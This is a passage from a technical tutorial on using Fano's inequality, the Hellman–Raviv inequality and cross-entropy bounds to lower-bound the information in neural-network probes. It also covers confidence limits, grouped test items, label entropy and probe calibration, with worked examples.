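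I(Y;R) ≥ h(0.10) − h(0.08) = 0.469 − 0.402 = 0.07 bits (0.05 nats).

A probe that always guessed the common label would have ε = 0.10, and the bound would be exactly zero. A constant guess carries no information, so the formula never gives a positive value for one.

With more than two labels, the bound can also be needlessly low. For example, suppose three labels have probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and a probe has ε = 0.30. The entropy of the labels is 0.74 nats and h(0.30) + 0.30 log 2 is 0.82 nats, so the bound is −0.08 nats, which is useless because mutual information is never negative.

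The term ε log(M − 1) is responsible because it allows for the worst case, in which the two labels that were not guessed are equally likely after every guess, each with probability 0.15. The rare label cannot have that probability after every guess, because only 1% of items have it. In general, a label distribution allows the worst case only if every label has a probability of at least ε/(M − 1). The running example meets this condition, since each label has probability 0.02 and ε/(M − 1) is 0.006.

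*Thermodynamic optimization of finite-time feedback protocols for Markov jump systems* (2025), which uses the inequality in physics, notes that the traditional form is generally not achievable for a fixed label distribution, and gives a version that is. In the three-label example, the label frequencies allow an uncertainty of at most 0.65 nats. This maximum occurs when the probe never guesses the rare label and each guess leaves probabilities of 0.70 for the guessed label, 0.29 for the other common label and 0.01 for the rare one. Using this maximum raises the bound from −0.08 to 0.74 − 0.65 = 0.09 nats. The correction may be worth making for a task with many rare labels, such as the words of a vocabulary.

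### When the bound is exact

If nothing is known except M and ε, nobody can improve on Fano's inequality. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states it as an exact maximum: among all pairs of label and observation with an error rate of at most ε, the largest remaining uncertainty equals h(ε) + ε log(M − 1). (This applies up to the error rate of blind guessing.)

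Sason and Verdú give the condition for reaching this maximum, which is that after every observation the guessed label has probability 1 − ε and each of the other labels has probability ε/(M − 1). In the running example, I(Y;R) would be exactly 2.13 nats if every vector left a probability of 70% on the probe's guess and about 0.6% on each of the other 49 labels.

A real representation is unlikely to behave like this. Some inputs are easier than others, and a probe for words or parts of speech will confuse similar labels more often than dissimilar ones. Both kinds of unevenness make the true information higher than the bound. Karim and colleagues express the difference, or slack, as a sum of two terms. They state it for equally likely labels, but the same algebra works for any H(Y):

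I(Y;Ŷ) = [H(Y) − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1)] + [h(ε) − H(E|Ŷ)] + ε [log(M − 1) − H(Y|Ŷ,E=1)].

The first bracket is the Fano bound. The other two terms are the slack from replacing H(E|Ŷ) and H(Y|Ŷ,E=1) with their upper limits in the proof, so neither can be negative.

The term h(ε) − H(E|Ŷ) is zero if every guess is equally reliable and larger if some guesses are more reliable than others. Suppose the probe in the uneven two-label task finds every item with the rare label but also assigns that label wrongly to 8% of all items. It is right 92% of the time. Its common-label guesses are always right, but only 56% of its rare-label guesses are. The remaining uncertainty is 0.18 × h(0.44) = 0.18 bits, so the guess carries 0.29 bits, more than four times the Fano bound of 0.07.

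The term ε [log(M − 1) − H(Y|Ŷ,E=1)] is zero if, after any wrong guess, all the other labels are equally likely. It grows if the errors follow a pattern. In the running example, suppose the 50 labels form 25 pairs of similar words, and the probe errs only by choosing the other member of the pair, equally often for every word. Knowing that a guess is wrong then reveals the right label, so H(Y|Ŷ,E=1) is zero. The guess carries 3.91 − 0.61 = 3.30 nats about the label, which is 1.17 more than the bound.

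The decomposition covers only the information in the guess, and the representation may carry more. A probe might give its guess a probability of 0.99 for one vector and 0.40 for another, and the guess alone loses this difference. The full gap between I(Y;R) and the Fano bound is therefore the two terms above plus I(Y;R) − I(Y;Ŷ). In the running example, this gap is at most 3.91 − 2.13 = 1.78 nats. The researcher can recover some of it from the probe's probabilities and from a table of which labels the probe confuses.

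### A high error rate does not show low information

The Fano bound is close to zero when the error rate is high, but the information may still be large. For example, a probe might always guess the label numbered one higher than the correct one, with label 1 following label 50. Every guess is wrong, so ε = 1 and the Fano bound is log 50 − log 49 = 0.02 nats. But shifting each guess back by one recovers the label, so the guess carries all 3.91 nats of information about it. A programming error could produce this result, for instance if the training code numbers the labels from 0 and the evaluation code numbers them from 1.

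Milder versions of this example exist at every error rate that matters here. A probe that is always right on 35 labels and cyclically shifts the other 15 by one place has an error rate of 30%. A probe that is right on one label and shifts the other 49 has an accuracy of 2%, the same as blind guessing. In both cases the guess still carries 3.91 nats.

Fano's inequality shows that low information implies high error. Karim and colleagues, who apply the bound to a language model's own output, comment that high error implies low used information, which doesn't follow from the inequality. The model's output may well carry little information when it is usually wrong, but showing that would require looking at which wrong answers the model gives.

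With two labels, the problem disappears for the guess itself. A guess that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, because whenever the guess is wrong, the other label is right. This is why the last column of the table rises again for error rates above 0.50. But even when the error rate is near 50%, R may contain a lot of information that the probe failed to extract.

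### Why a probe's error gives no upper bound

There are inequalities that convert an error rate into an upper bound on information, and it is tempting to pair one of them with Fano's to obtain a range. The best known is the Hellman–Raviv inequality, which Martin Hellman and Josef Raviv published in 1970 (Sason and Verdú also credit it to Baladová and to Chu and Chueh). With entropy in bits, it is

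ε* ≤ ½ H(Y|R).

Here ε* is the error rate of the best possible decoder, which computes the exact probability of each label given R and chooses the most likely one. Rearranging the inequality gives I(Y;R) ≤ H(Y) − 2ε* bits.

The proof shows why the decoder has to be the best possible one. For a given vector, let p be the probability of the most likely label, so the best decoder is wrong with probability 1 − p. If p is at least ½, the entropy of the labels is at least h(p), which in bits is at least 2(1 − p). If p is below ½, every label has a probability of at most p, so the entropy is at least −log₂ p, which is more than 2(1 − p). Averaging over vectors gives the inequality. The argument fails if p is the probability of a label other than the most likely one, and a probe may well predict such a label.

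If ε* were 0.30 in the running example, I(Y;R) would be at most 5.64 − 0.60 = 5.04 bits (3.50 nats). But 0.30 is the error of one probe, and the best decoder could do better, so the researcher knows only that ε* is at most 0.30. It could be zero, and then the upper bound on I(Y;R) is H(Y), which the researcher already knew. Training more probes can lower the known upper limit on ε* but can't rule out a better decoder.

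Even for the best decoder, the Hellman–Raviv inequality is weak when many labels remain plausible. *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* considers the extreme case where all M labels are equally likely after the observation. For 50 labels, the inequality gives an upper bound of ½ log₂ 50 = 2.82 on the error probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The alternative bound ε* ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(Y|R)), with entropy again in bits, gives 0.98, which is the exact error probability. The Hellman–Raviv inequality is tighter when H(Y|R) is below one bit.

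### Fano's inequality as a floor on error

Statisticians and information theorists mostly use Fano's inequality in the other direction. They start from a limit on the information and conclude that every decoder must make errors. For equally likely labels, Scarlett and Cevher write this as

ε ≥ 1 − (I(Y;R) + log 2)/log M.

If a representation carried only 2.13 nats about the 50 labels, any probe would have an error rate of at least 28% by this formula. The full form gives at least 30%, because it reverses the calculation in the running example.

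Such a floor can be far below the lowest achievable error, because the amount of information alone does not determine how useful it is for choosing a single label. If the researcher sorts the vectors into 8 clusters, the cluster number carries at most 2.08 nats, and the full form of the inequality gives a minimum error of 31%. But a probe that receives only 8 different inputs can output at most 8 different labels, and these account for 16% of the items, so its error is at least 84%.

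Scarlett and Cevher use yes-or-no observations as a simple example. If a decoder sees n of them, it has at most n bits of information, so its accuracy when choosing among M equally likely hypotheses is at most (n + 1)/log₂ M. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, apply the same reasoning to language models. In multi-hop question answering, a model has to combine several facts from different parts of a text. Wan and colleagues write C for the entropy of the model's output and β for the entropy of the answer given the question and the text, both in bits. The output cannot carry more than C bits about the answer. If the candidate answers are nearly equally likely, this gives

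accuracy ≤ (C + 1)/β

whenever β is greater than C + 1. With C = 200, for example, accuracy could be perfect up to β = 201 and would be at most 50% at β = 402.

They tested the idea on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with synthetic questions that each required one to four facts from a text of 500 to 10,000 tokens. They used F1 score in place of accuracy. When Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step before answering, its average F1 score fell from 1.00 on one-fact questions in the shortest texts to 0.09 on four-fact questions in the longest. They assumed that β increases with text length and the number of facts, and found that the formula matched the scores closely.

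The inequality is valid, but the fit is weak evidence that it explains the scores. Wan and colleagues did not measure β or C. They fitted four parameters to 24 average scores for each prompting method, and many falling curves would fit with that much freedom. The definition of β is a larger problem. A text that contains all the necessary facts determines the answer, so the entropy of the answer given the question and the text is zero, and the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. Treating the candidates as equally likely assumes a reader who cannot tell the relevant facts from the distractors, which is the failure the ceiling was supposed to explain.

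The fitted values are also implausibly large. The search for C started at 20 bits, so the ceiling falls below 100% only if β is above 21 bits. A β that large would require more than two million equally likely answers, far more than a text of 10,000 tokens can contain.

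## Making the bound hold with a limited test set

The bound of 2.13 nats in the running example assumes that the probe's true error rate, ε, is exactly 0.30. The researcher has seen only 120 errors in 400 test items, and a somewhat worse probe could have produced that result by luck. A probe with a true error rate of 0.33 makes 120 errors or fewer on about 11% of test sets of this size, and its Fano bound is only 1.99 nats. To make a claim that survives bad luck of this kind, the researcher replaces the observed error rate with an upper confidence limit, in four steps:

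1. Train the probe on the training data, and use separate validation data for every remaining choice, such as the layer, the type of probe and the moment to stop training. Then leave the probe alone.
2. Run the finished probe on test items that had no part in any of these choices, and count its errors.
3. From the number of errors, compute an upper limit, ε̄, by a method that gives a value at or above the true ε for at least 95% of test sets.
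4. Put ε̄ in place of ε in the Fano bound.

The 95% means that if many researchers followed these steps with fresh test sets, at least 95% of them would report a number no higher than the true I(Y;R).

### Why the limit can stand in for the error rate

The last step relies on the fact that overstating ε only lowers the Fano bound, up to the error rate of blind guessing. This holds for any number of labels, because the amount subtracted from H(Y), h(ε) + ε log(M − 1), has the slope

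log[(1 − ε)/ε] + log(M − 1).

The slope is positive until ε reaches 1 − 1/M.

The subtracted amount reaches its maximum, log M, at ε = 1 − 1/M, as *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) notes in a proof about how much an AI agent's memory must store. H(Y) is never more than log M, so the bound is at most zero there, and a researcher whose ε̄ is that high or higher should report zero. This can easily happen with two labels. A probe that gets 14 of 20 balanced items right has an observed error rate of 0.30, but blind guessing does at least as well 5.8% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore just above 0.50, and the result does not guarantee any information about the label.

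### Computing the limit

Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that needs only a pocket calculator. It applies to the average of N independent values that all lie between 0 and 1, and it says that the average falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Here each value is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct guess. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

ε̄ = (observed error rate) + √(log 20 / (2N)).

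For 400 items the added margin is 0.061, so ε̄ is 0.361 and the information is at least 1.85 nats (2.67 bits).

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any values between 0 and 1, so it is looser than necessary for a count of errors. If the items are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the exact limit, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the largest error rate ε at which 120 or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least 5%. This limit is 0.340, which raises the bound to 1.95 nats. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends it as the standard way to report a classifier's error. For a weather predictor that makes 38 errors in 100, with a 5% risk on each side, he gets a range for the true error rate of 0.26 to 0.50 from Hoeffding's inequality and 0.30 to 0.47 from the exact calculation.

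The difference matters most for very good probes. If the probe made no errors on the 400 items, Hoeffding's limit would still be 0.061, which gives a bound of 3.44 nats, while the exact limit would be 0.0075, which gives a bound of 3.84 nats.

Many evaluations of language models use neither method. Their intervals are the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, which relies on the central limit theorem (averages of many independent values are approximately normal). For a probe that makes no errors the standard error is zero, so this method would give a bound of the full 3.91 nats whether the test set had 400 items or four. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results with true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, this method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.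 Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the test items, also fell short of 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues regard the Clopper–Pearson interval as too wide and prefer a Bayesian interval or Wilson's interval, which approximates the binomial better than the normal formula does. They base this partly on coverage averaged over many possible accuracies. The Clopper–Pearson limit holds at least 95% of the time for every accuracy, which seems better for a bound meant as a guarantee. The choice makes almost no difference here, since Wilson's limit is 0.339 and the bound is again 1.95 nats.

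Statistical packages usually return a two-sided interval, and the upper end of a 95% interval leaves only a 2.5% risk that the true error rate is higher. In the running example, that upper end is 0.348, which lowers the bound to 1.91. A researcher who needs only a 95% upper limit should use the upper end of a 90% interval.

### How much a larger test set helps

The table keeps the accuracy at 70% and varies the number of test items.

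| Test items | Errors | ε̄ (Hoeffding) | Bound, in nats | ε̄ (exact binomial) | Bound, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.422 | 1.59 | 0.384 | 1.75 |
| 400 | 120 | 0.361 | 1.85 | 0.340 | 1.95 |
| 1,600 | 480 | 0.331 | 1.99 | 0.319 | 2.04 |
| ε known to be 0.30 | – | 0.300 | 2.13 | 0.300 | 2.13 |

Quadrupling the number of test items halves Hoeffding's margin. With that method, going from 100 to 400 items raises the bound by 0.26 nats, and going from 400 to 1,600 raises it by another 0.14. More items cannot raise the bound above 2.13 nats, because the rest of the gap to 3.91 comes from Fano's assumption about the pattern of errors. With 400 items and the exact limit, sampling error lowers the bound by 0.18 nats and that assumption may lower it by up to 1.78, so collecting more test items is probably not the best use of the researcher's time.

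The Fano bound does not depend on the number of coordinates in R, so a probe on 2,000 activations needs no more test items than a probe on two. It may, however, need far more training items to predict accurately.

### Why training accuracy will not do

Both limits require the probe to be fixed before the test items are drawn. If a probe memorized random labels, its training accuracy would give a bound of 3.91 nats, even though the representation carries no information about those labels.

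Allowing for this is possible in principle. Langford presents a result called the Occam's razor bound, which covers every classifier in a list of |H| candidates at once, including the one that fits the training data best. With Hoeffding's inequality it reads

ε ≤ (training error) + √[(log |H| + log 20)/(2N)].

If each of a linear probe's 100,000 weights is a 16-bit number, the list contains 2^1,600,000 probes, and log |H| is about 1.1 million. With 400 training items the margin is 37, which is useless because the rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 55 million items. Tighter bounds exist, including some that use how widely a classifier separates its examples, but Langford wrote in 2005 that only a small fraction of this work had proved useful on real problems. A held-out test set is much simpler, but it leaves the probe fewer items to learn from.

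### Choosing among layers

Researchers often train one probe per layer and report the best one. If they pick the layer on validation data and test only that layer, the usual upper confidence limit on the probe's error still applies. If they pick it by its score on the test set, that limit is too low, because which layer scores best depends partly on luck.

Suppose the network has 24 layers and each layer's limit has a 5% chance of falling below that layer's true error rate. If the 24 results were independent, at least one limit would be too low with probability 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. Limits from probes tested on the same items tend to be too low together, so the real probability is smaller by an unknown amount. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on one another. The researcher therefore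 allows each layer a 24th of the permitted 5%, which turns log 20 into log 480. The margin grows from 0.061 to 0.088, ε̄ becomes 0.388, and the bound falls from 1.85 to 1.73 nats. (The exact binomial method gives about 1.8.) All 24 bounds then hold together with at least 95% probability, so the researcher can plot the whole curve and not just its highest point.

This is the Occam's razor bound again, with 24 probes instead of 2^1,600,000. Langford's version also allows unequal shares if the researcher sets them before seeing the results. If she expects the last layer to be best, she can give it half of the 5% and divide the other half equally among the remaining 23. At 70% accuracy, the bound is then 1.82 nats for the last layer and 1.72 nats for any other layer.

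The list has to include everything that anyone tried on the test set. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies this rule automatically by correcting for every comparison it runs, whether or not the user reports it. Including every attempt widens the margin only slightly, because the margin depends on the count only through its logarithm. Three token positions at each of 24 layers make 72 probes, and the bound for the best of them is 1.70 nats, 0.03 less than for 24 probes.

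### Several labels at once

The union bound also applies when a claim adds several error rates together. In *F³*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study world-action models, which control a robot by jointly predicting what it will observe and what it should do. Their system cuts recordings of the robot's past attempts into short, reusable records. They want to know how much information a record loses about which goals the attempt reached, such as whether the gripper grasped the fork.

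For each goal k, a verifier predicts the outcome from the record alone. The outcome has m_k possible values, and the verifier is wrong with probability δ_k. By Fano's inequality, the uncertainty left about that goal is at most h(δ_k) + δ_k log(m_k − 1). The information the records lose about all K goals together is at most the sum of these amounts. This is an upper bound on information lost, whereas the aim of a probing study is a lower bound on information present. Both bounds require an upper limit on an error rate.

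To get that limit, Huang and colleagues propose to fix the verifier, label N held-out attempts independently, and use

δ̄_k = (observed error rate for goal k) + √(log(K/α)/(2N)).

With probability at least 1 − α, all K limits hold, and each can then replace δ_k if it is at most 1 − 1/m_k. The paper adds that the labels should not come from the model that serves as the verifier, since that model also decides what the goals are. The same caution applies to a probing study whose labels come from another language model, because the probe's measured error is only as reliable as the labels.

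Huang and colleagues give no measured error rates, so their bound has no numerical value yet. They also say that for goals with two outcomes it is informative only when the errors are small, and that its purpose is to show that the loss vanishes as the errors do. A calculation with invented numbers supports this. Suppose there are five yes-or-no goals and 400 labelled attempts, and the verifier is wrong on 5% of the attempts for each goal. At 95% confidence, every δ̄_k is 0.126, and the records may have lost up to 1.89 nats out of a possible 3.47, which is more than half. Even if the error rates were known to be exactly 5%, the limit would be 0.99 nats.

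Exact binomial limits would remove some of the looseness, lowering the 1.89 nats to about 1.41. The researcher can also use the fact that Fano's expression is concave in the error rate, as *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* does for a memory with many keys. If K goals have the same number of outcomes, the sum over them is at most K times the expression at their average error rate. The researcher then needs only one limit, on the share of the five verdicts that are wrong per attempt. That share lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without the factor K, and the limit on the loss is 1.75 nats. This method works best when the goals are about equally hard. If the verifier makes nearly all its errors on one goal, separate limits may be tighter.

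### Test items that are not independent

Langford calls independence of the test examples the only unverifiable assumption in his results, and probing studies routinely violate it. Words from one sentence share a topic and syntax, and prompts from one template share almost all their text. If some sentences are harder for the probe than others, its errors cluster by sentence, and 400 words provide less evidence than 400 independent draws.

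Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much grouped test items can increase the standard error on ordinary language-model benchmarks. He adds a term to the usual squared standard error for every pair of items in the same group, which is positive when the two tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which is equivalent to dividing the number of questions by about nine. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, but only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H, so the increase is hard to guess in advance.

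In the extreme case, all items in a group succeed or fail together, so each group counts as one observation. If the researcher's 400 words came from 100 sentences, four from each, she would have only 100 observations in this case. The first row of the table would then apply, and her bound would be 1.59 nats instead of 1.85.

The split between training and test data also has to keep groups intact, with all words of a sentence, or all prompts from a template, on the same side. Otherwise the probe may have learned something about a test item's label from its neighbours in the training set, and its accuracy measures how well it does on new words from sentences it has already partly seen.

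The usual remedy for the confidence limit is to resample whole groups. *evalci* draws sentences at random with replacement, keeps all the items of each sentence it draws, and recomputes the score. It repeats this many times to measure how much the score varies. This is reasonable with hundreds of groups but likely to be too optimistic with few, since Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from clustered standard errors were too narrow on small datasets.

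A cruder method has a guarantee when all groups are the same size. The researcher computes the error rate within each group and applies Hoeffding's inequality to these rates, with N as the number of groups. For 100 sentences the bound is again 1.59 nats, and it holds however strongly the words in a sentence depend on one another. Testing the same number of words, but one from each of 400 sentences, would give 1.85 nats.

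If the 400 prompts came from five templates, 80 from each, the bound would be only 0.19 nats, because five templates provide very little evidence about templates in general. The researcher can still make a narrower claim by defining the population as prompts from those five templates. If she draws the prompts independently from that population, they count as 400 items, and the bound of 1.85 nats holds for that population.

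Cross-validation also breaks independence, though less obviously. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher trains five probes, each on four fifths of the data, and tests each on the remaining fifth. With 400 labelled items, pooling the errors gives 400 test results, but these results affect one another because every item also helped to train four of the probes. The total also doesn't describe any single fixed probe. In 2005, Langford could report only weak general guarantees for this procedure. A safe alternative is to choose one fold in advance and use only its 80 items. At 70% accuracy, Hoeffding's method then gives a bound of 1.53 nats. Using so few items weakens the bound considerably, and a researcher who cannot accept that can instead report the cross-validated figure as an estimate without a guarantee.

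### The entropy of the labels

So far H(Y) has been exactly log 50, because the researcher made the labels equally likely. For labels that come with natural text, such as parts of speech, H(Y) has to be estimated from the data, and the estimate has its own sampling error.

The plug-in entropy is biased downward by about (M − 1)/(2N), or 0.06 nats for M = 50 labels and N = 400 items. This bias is safe here because a lower bound on information needs only a lower bound on H(Y). *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) makes the same observation for a bound on how well an attacker can reconstruct private data. Because the plug-in estimate errs downward, only its random fluctuation needs to be controlled. The Miller–Madow correction is therefore best left out, since it would raise the estimate, possibly above the true value.

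Antos and Kontoyiannis (2001), in *Convergence Properties of Functional Estimates for Discrete Distributions*, supply what is needed for the fluctuation. They show that replacing one of the N items changes the estimate by at most 2 log N/N, so the estimate cannot stray far from its average. In one-sided form, with risk α, their inequality gives

H(Y) ≥ (plug-in estimate) − log N × √(2 log(1/α)/N).

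The limits on H(Y) and ε can each take 2.5% of the 5% risk. With 400 labels, the deduction for H(Y) is 0.81 nats, which lowers a plug-in estimate of 3.85 nats to a guaranteed 3.04. Subtracting Fano's expression at the new ε̄ of 0.368 leaves a bound of 0.95 nats, down from the original 1.85.

Most of that deduction guards against distributions unlike the researcher's. When 50 labels are nearly equally common, the plug-in entropy estimate from 400 items typically varies by about 0.01 nats from sample to sample. *Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* (2021) derives error bounds from the observed sample and reports that they compare favourably with earlier ones, so they may be worth trying.

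The easier solution is to estimate H(Y) from more labels. H(Y) doesn't depend on the network or the probe, so the researcher can estimate it from any sample of the same population, including the training labels. With 100,000 independently drawn labels, the deduction shrinks to 0.10 nats and the final bound is 1.72 nats. Labels from whole sentences are again not independent, so N should be closer to the number of sentences.

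### Counting the possible labels

In Fano's inequality, M is the number of labels that can occur, including any missing from the test set, because a label's absence from a small test set doesn't prove that it can't occur.

With 50 equally likely labels and 400 test items, all 50 labels will almost always appear, so it hardly matters whether M counts the possible labels or only those in the test set. It matters a great deal for a label such as the next word, because 400 items can contain at most 400 different words, while the vocabulary may have 50,000. At an error rate of 0.30, using 400 for M would subtract 1.80 nats for the wrong guesses instead of the required 3.25, making the reported bound 1.45 nats too high.

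## Using the probe's probabilities and confusion table as well as its error rate

In the running example, the Fano bound may be up to 1.78 nats too low because it uses only the error rate. The researcher can close part of this gap by also using the probabilities that the probe assigns to the labels and the pattern of its mistakes.

### The cross-entropy bound

The probe assigns probability q(y|r) to label y given the vector r. Its log loss on an item is −log q for the item's true label, which is 0.11 nats if q is 0.90 and 4.61 nats if q is 0.01. The average log loss over new data is the cross-entropy.

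Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement*, derive a bound on information from it in a few lines. Let p(y|r) be the true probability of the label given the vector. Then

E[−log q(Y|R)] = E[−log p(Y|R)] + E[log (p(Y|R)/q(Y|R))].

The first term on the right is H(Y|R). The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones, which is never negative. The log loss is therefore at least H(Y|R), and

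I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(Y|R)].

The bound is usually credited to David Barber and Felix Agakov, who published it in 2003. It is lower than I(Y;R) by exactly the average divergence, so a probe with perfect probabilities would make the two equal. Like the Fano bound, it needs no assumption about the distribution of R. It is also more practical for training, because gradient descent can reduce a log loss directly but not an error count. Han and colleagues use the bound to train a weighted combination of a speech model's layers to carry as much information as possible about phonemes.

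### Fano's bound as a special case

Suppose the researcher throws away the probe's probabilities and keeps only its guesses. She then assigns probabilities herself, giving every guess 1 − ε and dividing the remaining ε evenly among the other M − 1 labels. The guess is right a fraction 1 − ε of the time, so the expected log loss is

−(1 − ε) log(1 − ε) − ε log[ε/(M − 1)] = h(ε) + ε log(M − 1).

Subtracting this from H(Y) gives the Fano bound exactly. The result is 2.13 nats in the running example, where the labels are equally likely, but the calculation works for any label distribution. Fano's inequality is the cross-entropy bound for a probe that assigns the same probability to its guess every time and splits the rest equally among the other labels.

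However, the probability that the probe gives to its guess has to match the probe's accuracy. The table varies only this probability and keeps the true accuracy at 70%.

| Stated confidence | Log loss, in nats | Cross-entropy bound, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.86 | 2.05 |
| 0.70 | 1.78 | 2.13 |
| 0.90 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| 0.999 | 3.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 3.93 | −0.02 |

All five probes make the same guesses, and R is the same in every row. Excessive confidence raises the log loss much more than excessive caution does. At a confidence of 0.999, each wrong guess leaves the true label with a probability of 0.001/49, which gives a log loss of 10.8 nats on that item, and the probe guesses wrong on 30% of the items.

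Probes trained on small datasets tend to be overconfident. Once a linear probe separates its training items perfectly, scaling up all its weights reduces the training loss further, so its probabilities drift towards 0 and 1 unless something limits the weights.

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) report both accuracy and log loss for five versions of a small vision-language model. They trained the model to produce intermediate vectors before answering a question about an image. A linear probe predicted the answer, one of four letters, from the 2,048 activations at the position where the model answers. There were 191 questions, and the entropy of the answers was 1.267 nats. The last column below applies Fano's inequality to their accuracies, without allowing for sampling error.

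| Model version | Probe accuracy | Log loss | Cross-entropy bound | Fano bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 69.1% | 1.151 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| N-LVR | 66.0% | 1.307 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D-LVR | 64.9% | 1.122 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| P-LVR-2 | 50.2% | 1.954 | 0 | 0.03 |
| P-LVR-3 | 48.7% | 1.935 | 0 | 0.01 |

The Fano bound is higher than the cross-entropy bound in every row. For N-LVR, the probe answers two thirds of the questions correctly, but its log loss exceeds the entropy of the answers. The cross-entropy bound is therefore negative, and Zhang and colleagues report it as zero. They interpret this as the probe being accurate but uncertain. Overconfidence seems to me a more likely explanation for the whole table.

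since the losses of P-LVR-2 and P-LVR-3 are well above log 4 = 1.39 nats, the loss of a probe that gives all four letters equal probability. Mere hesitation can't produce a loss that high. Each probe also had about 153 training questions for 2,048 activations, which is the situation in which a linear probe can separate its training data perfectly.

### Recalibration

The researcher can correct overconfidence without retraining the probe. The simplest way is to replace every stated confidence with the probe's accuracy on validation data and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, which recovers the Fano bound, apart from sampling error. Temperature scaling, a common alternative, keeps more of the probe's output. It divides all the probe's scores by one number, T, before the softmax, and picks the T with the lowest log loss on validation data. In the table row with a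 confidence of 0.999, T = 2.28 lowers every 0.999 to 0.70 and raises the bound from 0.67 to 2.13 nats.

Both repairs use only validation data, not the test items, so the bound remains valid. If the researcher chose T using the test items, the bound would be slightly too high, for the same reason that training accuracy is too high.

If a probe is perfectly calibrated, its cross-entropy bound is never below its Fano bound. Perfect calibration means that among all items for which the probe outputs a particular list of 50 probabilities, the labels occur with exactly those frequencies. The expected log loss is then the uncertainty about the label that remains once the list is known, so the cross-entropy bound equals the information that the list carries about the label. The probe's guess Ŷ is the label with the highest probability on the list, so the list carries at least I(Y;Ŷ), which is at least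 the Fano bound. Calibrating only the top probability doesn't guarantee this, because the probe may still assign the remaining probability to the wrong alternatives.

### When the probabilities beat Fano

The gain over Fano's bound comes from variation in the probe's confidence across items. Suppose the probe in the running example is right on 95% of one half of the items and 45% of the other half, so its overall accuracy is still 70%. If it gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 in the first half and 0.45 in the second, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, the bound is 3.52 nats for the first half and 1.08 nats for the second. The average is 2.30 nats, which is 0.17 more than Fano's bound.

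*Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* works out how far the cross-entropy bound can move at a fixed accuracy. Let a be the accuracy and q_min the smallest probability that the probe ever gives to a true label. Then *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* proves that

H(Y) − a log M + (1 − a) log q_min < cross-entropy bound < H(Y) − (1 − a) log 2.

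When the guess is right, the true label has the highest of the M probabilities, so its probability lies between 1/M and 1. When the guess is wrong, another label has a higher probability, so the true label's probability is at least q_min and less than ½. Taking logarithms and averaging gives the two limits.

At 70% accuracy with 50 labels and q_min = 0.001, the cross-entropy bound lies between −0.90 and 3.70 nats. Accuracy alone therefore constrains the bound very little in theory, though according to the paper it probably works well as a substitute in practice. The upper limit applies only to this probe's bound, so I(Y;R) itself could still be 3.91 nats.

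### Choosing among probe families

Every probe gives a valid lower bound, so a researcher who tries several can keep the highest if she chooses the probe on validation data or corrects for the selection. *InfoTaxa* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and Petersson, 2026) compared four kinds of probe on 47,260 insect specimens, each with a photograph, a DNA barcode and a taxonomic classification. Frozen networks turned the photographs and DNA into vectors, from which the probes predicted each specimen's family or species. The table gives the probes' cross-entropy bounds, converted from bits to nats.

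| Label | Vector | H(Y) | Linear | One small network | Wider network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Image | 4.25 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 3.87 |
| Family | DNA | 4.25 | 3.42 | 4.21 | 4.21 | 3.84 |
| Species | Image | 8.18 | 6.67 | 6.69 | 6.52 | 5.87 |
| Species | DNA | 8.18 | 7.64 | 8.08 | 8.03 | 7.35 |

The wider network never beat the small one, so extra capacity did not tighten the bound. For images, the linear probe did about as well as the small network, but for predicting family labels from DNA it was 0.79 nats worse. Someone using only linear probes would have concluded that the images contain more information about an insect's family than the DNA does, whereas the small network gives the opposite order.

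The linear probe's bound for families is also lower than it needs to be. Its log loss on DNA was 0.82 nats for families but 0.54 for species. Each species belongs to one family, so the researcher can get a family's probability by adding up the probabilities of its species. The true family's probability is then at least as high as the true species', so the log loss for families is at most 0.54 nats. This raises the bound from 3.42 to at least 3.71 nats with no further training.

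Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also shuffled the labels and retrained the image probes. The held-out log loss was no better than that of a predictor that uses only the label frequencies, so the estimated information was zero at every rank. This is a good check for programming errors that leak test labels into training. It would not detect near-duplicate specimens on both sides of the split, because shuffling gives the duplicates different labels, so having one in the training set no longer helps the probe predict the other's label.

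Their values are estimates without confidence limits. The values also include the Miller–Madow correction to H(Y), which adds about 0.05 nats for species. The correction is small here, but a strict lower bound would leave it out.

### Confidence limits for a log loss

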